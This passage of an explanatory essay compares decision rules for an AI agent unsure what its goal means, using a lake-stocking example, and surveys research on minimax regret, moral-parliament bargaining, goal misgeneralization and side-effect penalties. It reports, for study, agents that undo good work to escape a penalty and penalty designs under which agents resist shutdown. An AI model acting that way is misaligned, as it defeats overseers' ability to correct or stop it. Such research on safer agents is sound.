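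The units still matter. If a fish under C were worth more than 1.6 times as much as one under A or B, the gate's regret under C would exceed 8 and the agent would clean the gravel bed. If the agent averaged instead, it would not switch until the ratio reached 12.8. Minimax regret is therefore much more sensitive to this exchange rate, which the founders' letters do not specify.

### Mixing the worst score and the best

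The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted mean of its worst and best results. Applied to readings, this rule, now usually called *alpha-maxmin*, is

V(a) = α · (lowest score of a) + (1 − α) · (highest score of a)

With α at 1 this is maximin, and with α at 0 the agent considers only the best case.

*Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) separates the uncertainty a person perceives from their attitude toward it. It starts with preferences that survive when the person mixes both options with any third one in the same proportions. These preferences amount to unanimity over a set of probability distributions, as in Bewley's theory, and the set represents the uncertainty the person perceives. A coefficient between 0 and 1 then describes their aversion to it, with maximin at the extreme of aversion. Ghirardato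 and colleagues argue that a general theory needs the whole range because people in experiments sometimes seek out this kind of uncertainty.

At the lake, opening the gate scores 10 − 14α, cleaning the gravel bed scores 2 − α, and waiting scores 0. The agent opens the gate if α is below 8/13 (about 0.62) and cleans the gravel bed if α is higher.

An intermediate α can also favour an option that neither extreme would pick. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. The bet with the highest worst-case expected payoff pays 2.35 either way, while the bet with the highest best-case expected payoff pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. With α between about 0.14 and 0.83, alpha-maxmin would choose a third bet, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.

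The rule ignores everything between the extremes. The gate's score under B could fall from 8 to −3 without changing the choice. The rule can also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if two acts have the same result when some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it doesn't. Suppose the lake agent adds a reading on which "trout" meant a fish that died out long ago, so every action scores 0. The gravel bed's worst score drops from 1 to 0 and the gate's stays at −4, which raises the threshold for α to 2/3. An agent with α at 0.64 would switch from the gravel bed to the gate because of a reading on which both score the same.

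### Averaging with extra weight on low scores

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, keep the credences and add caution separately. With readings in place of their probability distributions, the rule is

V(a) = Σ cᵢ · φ(Uᵢ(a)), summed over the readings i

where cᵢ is the credence in reading i and φ is an increasing function. If φ is concave, so that its graph flattens as scores rise, a loss lowers the total by more than an equal gain raises it.

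Their own theory concerns doubt about facts. They imagine a manager whose experts give different probabilities that a venture will succeed. The manager may guess that a particular expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but trust that guess less than a known 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and so want to act more cautiously on it. In this model the credences represent the manager's beliefs and φ represents the extra caution. Maximin does not separate the two, because a wider set of distributions can reflect either more doubt or more caution.

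Klibanoff and colleagues measure caution by the ratio −φ″/φ′. They prove that raising every score by the same amount never changes the agent's choices if and only if φ is linear, which gives plain averaging, or exponential:

φ(x) = −e^(−kx) / k

Here k is the coefficient of aversion, which is positive for a cautious agent. The rule ranks actions in the same order as the formula from Hahami and colleagues in the previous section, with k equal to 1/β, so it approaches maximin as k grows. For each action, the table gives the certain score that the agent would consider equally good.

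| k | Gravel bed | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 1.90 | 7.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 4.96 |
| 0.38 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.84 | −1.70 |

The agent opens the gate if the coefficient is below about 0.38 and cleans the gravel bed if it is higher. The value of cleaning the gravel bed hardly changes with the coefficient because its three scores are close together.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth rule from different axioms. They also study the special case of a person who believes that enough data would reveal the right distribution, but the lake agent can't expect such data about its goal.

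Some developers who train several reward models approximate this rule by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean score. Hahami and colleagues show that this shortcut matches the exponential rule exactly when the scores follow a bell curve. The gate's scores don't, since two are high and one is far below them. With the multiple set at k/2, the shortcut would keep choosing the gate until k reached about 0.73, nearly twice the correct threshold. At high k, it is too pessimistic. With k at 3, it would value the gate at −16.7, although no reading scores it below −4. Hahami and colleagues point out this second flaw but still recommend the shortcut when there are only a few reward models, because so few scores give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance.

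### When one reading opposes the others

Reading D, on which every trout counts against the goal, had a credence of only 0.001 but still paralysed both maximin and the agreement rule. It affects the three intermediate rules differently.

| Rule | Readings A, B and C | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Gate | Gravel bed |
| Alpha-maxmin | Gate if α is below 0.62, otherwise gravel bed | Gate if α is below 0.5, otherwise wait |
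| Smooth rule | Gate if k is below 0.38, otherwise gravel bed | Gate if k is below 0.37, gravel bed up to 3.45, then wait |

Waiting is the best action under D, so opening the gate now has a regret of 10. Waiting also has a regret of 10, under A, while the gravel bed's largest regret is still 8. Minimax regret therefore avoids paralysis, but it gives D as much influence as A. If the agent could open the gate partway, with scores in proportion, it would open it halfway, because its regret would then be 5 under both A and D. It would lose half of the gate's average benefit because of a reading it almost entirely rejects, and the result would be the same if its credence in D were one in a billion.

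Alpha-maxmin with D has no moderate setting. The gate scores 10 − 20α and the gravel bed 2 − 4α, so both scores reach zero when α is one half. A tiny increase in α there moves the agent from the boldest action to doing nothing, and the gravel bed is never the sole best choice.

The smooth rule barely reacts because it multiplies D's contribution by D's credence. Very strong aversion can still give an unlikely reading enough weight to stop the agent, but if D's credence were one in a billion, k would have to exceed about 10.4, roughly three times the level needed at one in a thousand.

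### How a rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret depends on the menu of available actions, though not on the default. Suppose the agent, choosing among the original three readings, realises that it could remove the hatchery fish and the crosses with nets so that the native strain can spread. This would score −5 under A, −5 under B and 9 under C. Its largest regret is 15, so the agent rejects it. But the best available score under C is now 9 instead of 1, which raises the gate's regret there from 5 to 13. The gravel bed's largest regret is still 8, so the agent switches to cleaning the gravel bed. Adding an option that the agent rejects has therefore lowered its average score by 5.9 points.

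Averaging, alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule score each action separately, so the new option doesn't affect the choice between the old ones. Under minimax regret, the choice can depend on how many options the agent's search finds. Someone who wanted the gate to stay shut could suggest an extreme rescue plan for the native strain, knowing the agent would turn it down. The agent may also change its mind partway through a plan as options open and close.

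This matters to designers who want to reuse what they learn about people's values. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare hypothetical policies for allocating donor hearts by their overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant and fairness between groups. From about 40 questions per participant, they estimated the weight each person gave each result. They considered minimax regret but wanted estimates they could reuse as donor supply and medical practice changed. A bound on regret for one set of feasible policies generally doesn't carry over to another set, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does. They averaged the participants' weights and searched for a policy to match. The policy they found achieved 95 per cent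 of the value possible with hindsight, against 66 per cent for the current US policy.

Zilberstein and colleagues also show how to make regret reusable. If the designer calculates regret over every possible mix of results on a standard scale, not just the feasible ones, a small regret guarantees accurate weights. The same method would set the lake agent's menu in advance. But that menu would include outcomes the agent can't bring about, so regret would no longer measure what the agent gave up by choosing one available action over another.

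### Learning rewards and training agents with regret

Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to a planning program that is given a model of how its actions change the world, but only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. An imaginary adversary picks the rewards that make the program's plan fall furthest short of the best alternative. The adversary must use the same rewards throughout the plan, unlike in the step-by-step version of Rob's planning. This makes exact regret slow to compute. They could compute it only for small problems, though an approximation came close.

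The program then narrows the bounds by asking whether a particular reward is at least a certain amount. One strategy always asks about the reward with the widest bounds. A second also considers how often the current plan, or the adversary's best alternative to it, would collect that reward. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the second strategy found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68 per cent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the bounds, remained. The first strategy cut the uncertainty to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its questions had little bearing on the choice of plan.

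In a larger test, the program allocated computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the possible rewards. With the corresponding maximin strategy, the questions covered 68 per cent. These results favour using regret to choose which doubts to resolve, but the simulated user always answered correctly.

More recent work uses regret during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. In one task, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that heads for the corner scores almost perfectly on average. Under minimax regret, a second program searches for mazes where the mouse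 falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to have the cheese somewhere else, so the mouse has to learn to find it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its average score on any later mix of the same mazes is within that margin of the best possible. In their experiments, ordinary training taught the wrong goal in two of three tasks unless roughly 10 per cent of the training mazes distinguished the two goals. In the cheese task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent did. But regret is hard to estimate when the best possible score is unknown. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. The same method did well in all three tasks when the researchers supplied exact best scores, as long as at least a few training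 mazes distinguished the goals.

They also find that training for the worst score can produce the wrong goal when even the best policy scores poorly in some mazes. If one maze is impossible, for example, the worst score is zero whatever the mouse learns. Regret in that maze is also zero, so the maze has no effect on training for minimax regret.

In this work the designers know the true goal and can reward it reliably, even in rare mazes. The theorem concerns regret across different mazes, not different readings of a goal, so it wouldn't help the lake agent work out what "trout" means. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal itself as uncertain in rare situations.

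### Choosing how cautious to be

Alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule each need a number that the goal doesn't supply. Economists can estimate a person's aversion from their choices between gambles, but the lake's founders left only letters and stocking records. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the existing penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during training. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two need not be equal. How far a model may drift is a separate question from how much its developers should distrust the reward.

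A designer can at least check what a given number implies. With α at 8/13, an action that could lose trout beats waiting only if its best score is more than 1.6 times its worst loss, however unlikely that loss is. With k at 0.38, the agent waits rather than take any action that loses two hundred fish under readings with half the total credence, no matter how many fish it gains under the others. With k at 0.1, that limit is about 690 fish. A designer who thinks the limit at 0.38 is too strict and the limit at 0.1 is about right should have the agent open the gate.

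## Treating the readings as parties that bargain or vote

Alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule both require the designer to decide how cautious the agent should be. Other proposals treat the readings as parties that vote or bargain over what the agent does, each with influence in proportion to its credence. Philosophers devised these methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

### A parliament that votes by lottery

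Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, imagines a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support and then vote. Under ordinary majority voting, delegates with 51 per cent of the seats would have no reason to bargain, so Bostrom has all delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. The metaphor seems roughly right to him. Under this model, someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give some income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

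In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea and call the lottery *proportional chances voting*. In their example, Kira would enjoy pork pie most for dinner, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a rule against eating pork. The view in which she has the most credence recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly and those who object to the other dishes would bargain against them.

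At the lake, A would have 50 delegates, B 40 and C 10. Without deals, the gate would get 90 votes and the gravel bed 10, so the agent would open the gate. The earlier plan of opening the gate and fencing off a tributary, which scores 9, 7 and 1 on A, B and C, makes a deal possible. C's delegates lose nothing by voting for this plan instead of the gravel bed, and their switch helps A and B, so C's delegates can ask for some votes in return. No reading loses by a deal that gives the fenced plan between 10 and 60 per cent of the votes and the plain gate the rest. At 60 per cent the agent builds the fence, but at 40 per cent it doesn't. The parliament's rules don't determine which deal the delegates reach. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the rules fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

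### From moral theories to readings of a goal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a standard formula from bargaining theory. They have to assume that every moral theory ranks gambles by expected utility, though some do not. The assumption holds for readings, because each reading is a utility function.

The reasons for wanting a compromise apply less well to an ambiguous goal. Newberry and Ord liken rival theories to groups of citizens with deeply held values, but a reading, unlike a citizen, has no claim to fair treatment. Bargaining between readings is therefore justified only if it protects against a wrong reading without losing too much value, or avoids the need for a common scale.

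### The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if no bargain is struck. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version weighted by credence:

N(a) = Π (Uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^cᵢ, multiplied over the readings i

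Here dᵢ is reading i's score at the disagreement point, cᵢ is the credence in that reading, and a can be a lottery over several actions. No reading can score below its disagreement score.

Multiplying all of one reading's scores by ten multiplies N by the same factor for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how much a fish under C is worth compared with a fish under A, which it would need to know to use averaging or minimax regret.

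The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, however. Suppose the agent waits if the readings can't agree. A lottery that opens the gate with probability q and otherwise cleans the gravel bed has expected scores of 2 + 8q under A, 2 + 6q under B and 1 − 5q under C. The weighted product is highest when q is about 0.15. If the readings can't agree, the agent could instead let each one dictate the action with a probability equal to its credence. A and B would open the gate and C would clean the gravel bed, so the gate would open with probability 0.9. Bargaining would leave that lottery unchanged, because any change would make at least one reading worse off.

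Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider setting each reading's disagreement score at the lowest score that any available action gives it.

| Disagreement point | Chance of opening the gate | Average score | Chance after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 15% | 2.8 | 0%: the agent waits |
| Each reading dictates in proportion to its credence | 90% | 7.2 | 90% |
| Each reading's lowest score | 87% | 7.0 | 87% |

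When waiting is the disagreement point, C has a strong position because it has little to gain from a deal. Even if its credence fell to one in a million, the gate's chance would rise only to 20 per cent, since a higher chance would leave C worse off than waiting. Reading D, on which trout count against the goal, has an even stronger position. Any lottery that scores above zero under A scores below zero under D, so no bargain is possible and the result is paralysis. If the disagreement point is instead a lottery that picks one reading to decide, D has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked and hardly affects the result.

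Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that nothing in the world determines which point is right. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what they would do if talks failed. Under the third option, removing waiting from the list of actions also raises the gate's chance from 87 to 90 per cent, even though waiting is worse than cleaning the gravel bed under A, B and C. This happens because the removal changes the lowest scores under A and B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest taking the lowest scores only from actions that no other action beats under every theory.

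### Caution that applies only on average

Maximising N is the same as maximising the credence-weighted mean of the logarithms of the gains. The formula therefore resembles the smooth rule, with the logarithm giving extra weight to low scores. But it first averages over the lottery within each reading, so it is cautious only about differences between readings. In the 15 per cent lottery, C's expected score of 0.24 looks safe, even though the lake loses four hundred native trout about one time in seven.

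The effect is stronger when more extreme actions are available. Suppose the agent can again net out all but the native strain, an action that scores −5, −5 and 9 under the three readings. With waiting as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution no longer includes the gravel bed. The agent opens the gate with a probability of about 66 per cent and otherwise uses the nets. The expected score is higher than that of waiting under all three readings, but whichever action the agent takes will be worse than waiting under at least one of them.

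Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious flaw. They describe a donor, James, who is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. The Nash formula can favour a split, but it rates a split no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one charity. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

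A designer could have the agent take the most likely action in the agreed lottery instead of drawing at random. With the original three actions, the agent would clean the gravel bed, as it would under maximin, if the disagreement point was waiting. If the disagreement point was either of the others, it would open the gate, as it would under averaging. The choice of disagreement point would therefore determine which of the two rules the agent's action matched.

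### Bargaining over one decision or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the result of bargaining depends on how an agent divides up its decisions. They describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories. One gives much more weight to the donation, the other to the killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a coin twice, and each theory's expected score is 0. If they bargain over both choices at once, each concedes the choice it gives less weight, and each scores 9 out of a possible 10.

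The same thing can happen at the lake. Suppose the agent also has a small grant to spend. It can buy a hundred hatchery trout, which scores 1 under A and 0 under B and C. Or it can replace six hundred trout of hatchery descent with native ones, all hatched in the lake, which scores 6 under C and 0 under A and B. The disagreement point is again to do nothing.

| How the readings bargain | Result | A | B | C |
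|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 15% chance of the gate; 83% chance of buying hatchery trout | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Together | Open the gate and add native trout | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Bargaining over both decisions together is better under every reading than bargaining over each separately. Averaging gives the same result either way, because opening the gate and adding native trout each have the highest average. An agent that bargains has to foresee the second decision before it makes the first.

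Newberry and Ord write that the parliament faces this dilemma too. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can choose a series of actions that is worse than another series according to every theory. If it takes a lifetime of decisions at once, the problem becomes too complicated to solve. They also show that the parliament's majorities can form a cycle, preferring a first option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

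In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of averaging, which first rescales the theories' scores to a common spread. In the version published in 2024, they instead concluded that bargaining was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Trading shares of the resources

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends bargaining with a different disagreement point. The paper treats each theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory and may spend it as it likes. The theories trade only when a trade benefits every theory involved.

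In one example, Jane splits her credence equally between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If each theory controlled half of her money, one half would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above that outcome, so a bargain between them puts all the money into nets.

Averaging led Demski's agent to make only paperclips, but under this rule it would make 51 paperclips and 49 staples. A choice such as whether a gate should be open can't be divided this way. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery as the disagreement point. If the theories fail to agree, one is drawn at random, with its chance set by its credence, and it decides alone. The theories can still agree before the draw on what the winner will do.

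They illustrate this with a flooding mine that has ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory values all the animals equally and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. If each theory had an even chance of saving its preferred group, their expected scores would be 15 and 7.5. Leaving both shafts alone saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, for scores of 18 and 9, so the theories agree to do that.

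When no deal removes the lottery, the person can either draw at random or take the likeliest option. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the choice open. One of them finds drawing at random plausible even when a life is at stake, and another finds it wildly unattractive. If the lake agent takes the likeliest option, it opens the gate, so in this example the defence of bargaining leads to the same choice as averaging.

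Their answer to the problem of dividing up decisions is to count as options whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This is sensible advice for people, but it means that an artificial agent that became better at planning could act differently at the lake, even if its credences and scores stayed the same.

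### Voting in simulated dilemmas

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained programs to act under several moral theories at once in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save others. Each theory had its own reward and a credence fixed by the researchers, who wanted each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards.

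Their first method, *Nash voting*, gives every theory the same budget of votes for a whole task. At each step, the theories draw on their budgets to vote for or against the possible actions. The program weights each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. A separate learner casts the votes for each theory and tries to get as much as possible for that theory from its budget.

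The learners vote tactically, which causes two problems. A learner may use its whole voting budget on an action it only slightly prefers, so a theory gets no extra influence when the stakes are higher under it. An action that is no learner's first choice can't win, even if it is the best compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman found situations in which each flaw led to seemingly unacceptable results. They also had trouble getting the learners to settle into stable strategies. Deducting the square of the votes from the budget, which theorists generally favour, made the instability worse than deducting in simple proportion.

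Their second method, *variance voting*, prevents tactical voting by calculating each theory's votes from its expected future rewards. From each action's expected reward under a theory, it subtracts the theory's mean over the available actions, divides by a measure of how widely the theory's scores typically vary, and weights the result by credence. In the single decision at the lake, an agent using this method opens the gate. It would switch to the gravel bed if its credence in C rose above about 0.44, compared with 0.59 under ordinary averaging. The threshold is lower because C's scores vary least, so rescaling enlarges them.

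Variance voting was more easily swayed by irrelevant options than Nash voting in the experiments. In the lake example, suppose C's credence is 0.5 and A and B share the rest in their usual proportions. With the original three actions, variance voting picks the gravel bed. If the agent also considers netting out the hatchery fish, it rejects the nets but now opens the gate, because the new option widens the spread of C's scores more than A's or B's and so shrinks C's other votes. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any voting system without a random element must either let one voter dictate, sometimes choose an option that every voter likes less than another, or let irrelevant options affect the result.

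### When extreme parties gain power

A more troubling weakness of proportional chances voting is that a group can win larger concessions the more harm it sincerely wants to do. Critics pointed this out after others proposed using the method to combine the wishes of all humanity into a goal for one powerful AI. Suppose a few people want everyone else to suffer terribly. Their delegates can vote for that outcome, and the other delegates must act as if it had a small chance of winning. To remove that chance, the other delegates will agree to almost anything less bad in return for a different vote.

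A reading of a goal can have the same kind of leverage. Suppose one delegate in a thousand represents a reading on which the founders wanted the lake poisoned. If poisoning would kill 100,000 trout, A's delegates face an expected loss of a hundred fish, and would give up to that many to change the delegate's vote. If it would kill a million, they would give up to a thousand, as many as the open gate would bring in. A deal is possible whenever the delegate prefers a certain concession to a one-in-a-thousand chance of the poisoning.

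Variance voting can also give an extreme reading too much influence. A reading that scores one of n options at 1 and the rest at 0 has a very small spread when n is large, so rescaling puts its favourite ahead of the others by about √n. If the other readings' scores are evenly spread, such a reading with a credence of 0.001 could outvote all of them combined once there were more than about 12 million options.

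One reply is that such parties are rare when the uncertainty is within a single mind. Few people give any credence to a moral theory that calls for destroying what matters under their other theories. Readings of one goal should usually overlap as well, though D is an exception. By contrast, a group of billions of people will certainly include some who want to harm others.

Another reply is to limit how bad any outcome can be on each party's scale, so that a slim chance of the worst outcome counts for little. This works only if the worst outcome is not much worse than the concession the extreme party demands, but a powerful AI could probably find something far worse. Forbidding bluffs would not help either, because these parties want what they vote for.

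A third reply removes the threat by allowing only outcomes that no party considers worse than having the AI do nothing. Nobody could then vote for poisoning the lake or tormenting other people. But every party would gain a veto, and with billions of people some demands would almost certainly conflict. If one person could not accept any AI that left a certain temple in ruins, and another could not accept any AI that rebuilt it, one of them would veto whatever the AI proposed, and it could not act at all.

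## Does doing nothing deserve special standing?

The agreement rule protects whichever action the designer names as the default. At the lake that has been waiting, but the gate might already stand open when the agent takes over, or the fisheries office might clean the gravel bed every year as routine. With the original readings, A, B and C, the rule gives these results:

| Default action | What the agreement rule selects | Average score | Score if C is true |
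|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Small step | 1.9 | 1 |
| Small step | Small step | 1.9 | 1 |
| Large step | Large step | 7.8 | −4 |

If the gate is open by default, it stays open, because readings A and B both rule out any change. Maximin makes the same three choices as the agreement rule if the designer scores the default as zero, while averaging and minimax regret choose the open gate in all three cases. The agreement rule therefore loses either 5.9 points on average or nothing, depending on the choice of default, which has no bearing on what "trout" means. Once reading D is added, the agreement rule keeps any default.

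Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, shows that this kind of caution is closely tied to having a default. Bewley assumed inertia, but Ortoleva assumes only that an option gains appeal when it becomes the status quo. From this and some standard axioms, he derives a person who behaves in much the same way. In one version of his model, the same person averages with a single distribution when there is no status quo. Given the same evidence, a lake agent built this way would open the gate if it had no status quo, but would clean the gravel bed if it regarded waiting as the status quo.

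### Three ways to define inaction

"Doing nothing" is hard to define once the world changes by itself. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop reinforcement-learning agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

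total reward = task reward − β · (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

Here β sets the size of the penalty for causing change. A penalty lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, whereas a ban on irreversible changes would never allow it.

The baseline could be the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a goal square, but with most of the penalties they tried, it also took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change.

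Another candidate is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the meal, but it can lead the agent to undo its good work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It did this because the vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty continued for as long as the vase was intact.

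Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to break it afterwards. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The remedy is to compare the predicted results of taking the action and then doing nothing with those of not taking the action.

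Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds. All the versions below avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. In the other three worlds, they differed in whether they left a moving pallet alone, kept a rescued vase safe and accepted being switched off.

| Version of the penalty | Leaves the pallet alone | Keeps the vase safe | Accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
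| Compared with the starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Compared with never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compared with inaction at this step, looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, looking ahead but penalising only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No |

Similar choices arise at the lake. Suppose a storm breaks the gate open. If the default is to restore the starting state, C vetoes leaving the gate open and the agent shuts it. If the default is to do nothing, A and B veto shutting it, so it stays open. Suppose instead that the agent opened the gate last week because of a software fault. The agent shuts the gate if the default is to return the lake to how it would have been without the agent. But if the default is to do nothing from now on, the agreement rule keeps the gate open, even though the agent opened it by mistake.

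### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

The penalty also needs a measure of distance. A simple one is how hard it would be to return to the baseline, but this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state.

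Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, asks how an action would affect the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|, summed over the other goals i

Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under goal i after taking action a. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, so penalising only losses would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes people want.

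The other goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They explain that spilling paint or breaking equipment interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals will often protect the right one too. Maximin and the agreement rule don't protect a reading outside the set in this way. At the lake, though, a penalty based on random goals would probably give the loss of the native strain no special weight, and it would also apply to the arrival of a thousand new fish.

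Too large a penalty can paralyze the agent again. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total reward the agent could collect under the other goals if it did nothing, then multiply it by a weight, λ. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the task, which reduced every other Qᵢ to zero. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and the net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent does something useful.

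These experiments used tiny worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical in larger ones because it compares every pair of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' method to other ways of scoring actions. The extended version adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer no longer has to guess λ but still has to specify the baseline action.

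### Reasons to protect the default

People know the default and have planned around it, as anglers, downstream farmers and the fisheries office have with the shut gate. The lake table leaves this out because its readings score only trout. Familiarity also makes mistakes easier to notice. The office knows how the lake behaves with the gate shut, but would be learning about an open gate at the same time as the agent.

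The current state may also reveal what people want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method by Shah and colleagues that assumes people have already arranged the starting state to suit their preferences. If the founders could have opened the gate and never did, that is some evidence for C. But an averaging agent can respond to this evidence by raising its credence in C, so the argument doesn't support a veto.

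Consent provides a stronger argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligent AI. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. The lake agent has a similar problem on a small scale. The founders asked for as many trout as possible, but the readings of that request differ on whether it authorised replacing the native strain. If the agent opened the gate, it would settle that question for the founders.

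This argument is strongest when the change is irreversible. If the agent waits, people can still open the gate next year, but they cannot bring back a strain that has died out. Irreversibility can also be a reason to act. If the gate were already open and the native trout were disappearing, the agent would have the same reason to shut it. People also haven't necessarily consented to what happens when nobody acts. The gravel beds might be slowly silting up, for example, without the anglers ever having agreed to it.

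### The reversal test

People often prefer things as they are for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and another had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.7 per cent chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

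Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status-quo bias. They ask anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. If the answer is yes, that person needs to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels of most quantities are not optimal in this way, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were.

An agent that includes both A and D does badly on this test. The agreement rule stops it from raising or lowering the total number of trout, yet the present total isn't best under any reading. More trout would be better under A, and fewer would be better under D. A defender could reply that the agent makes no claim about the best number and only declines to act without agreement. Bostrom and Ord leave room for this reply, since they discuss only whether consequences are good and set aside moral constraints on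 how people bring them about. The test is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the default is better than to the argument from consent.

Bostrom and Ord also discuss legitimate ways for a defence of the status quo to pass the reversal test. Change can be expensive in itself, which may justify the United States keeping its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Change can also be risky, but they answer that surprises can be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from change exceed the expected gains. An averaging agent uses that standard, but a supporter of maximin would reject it.

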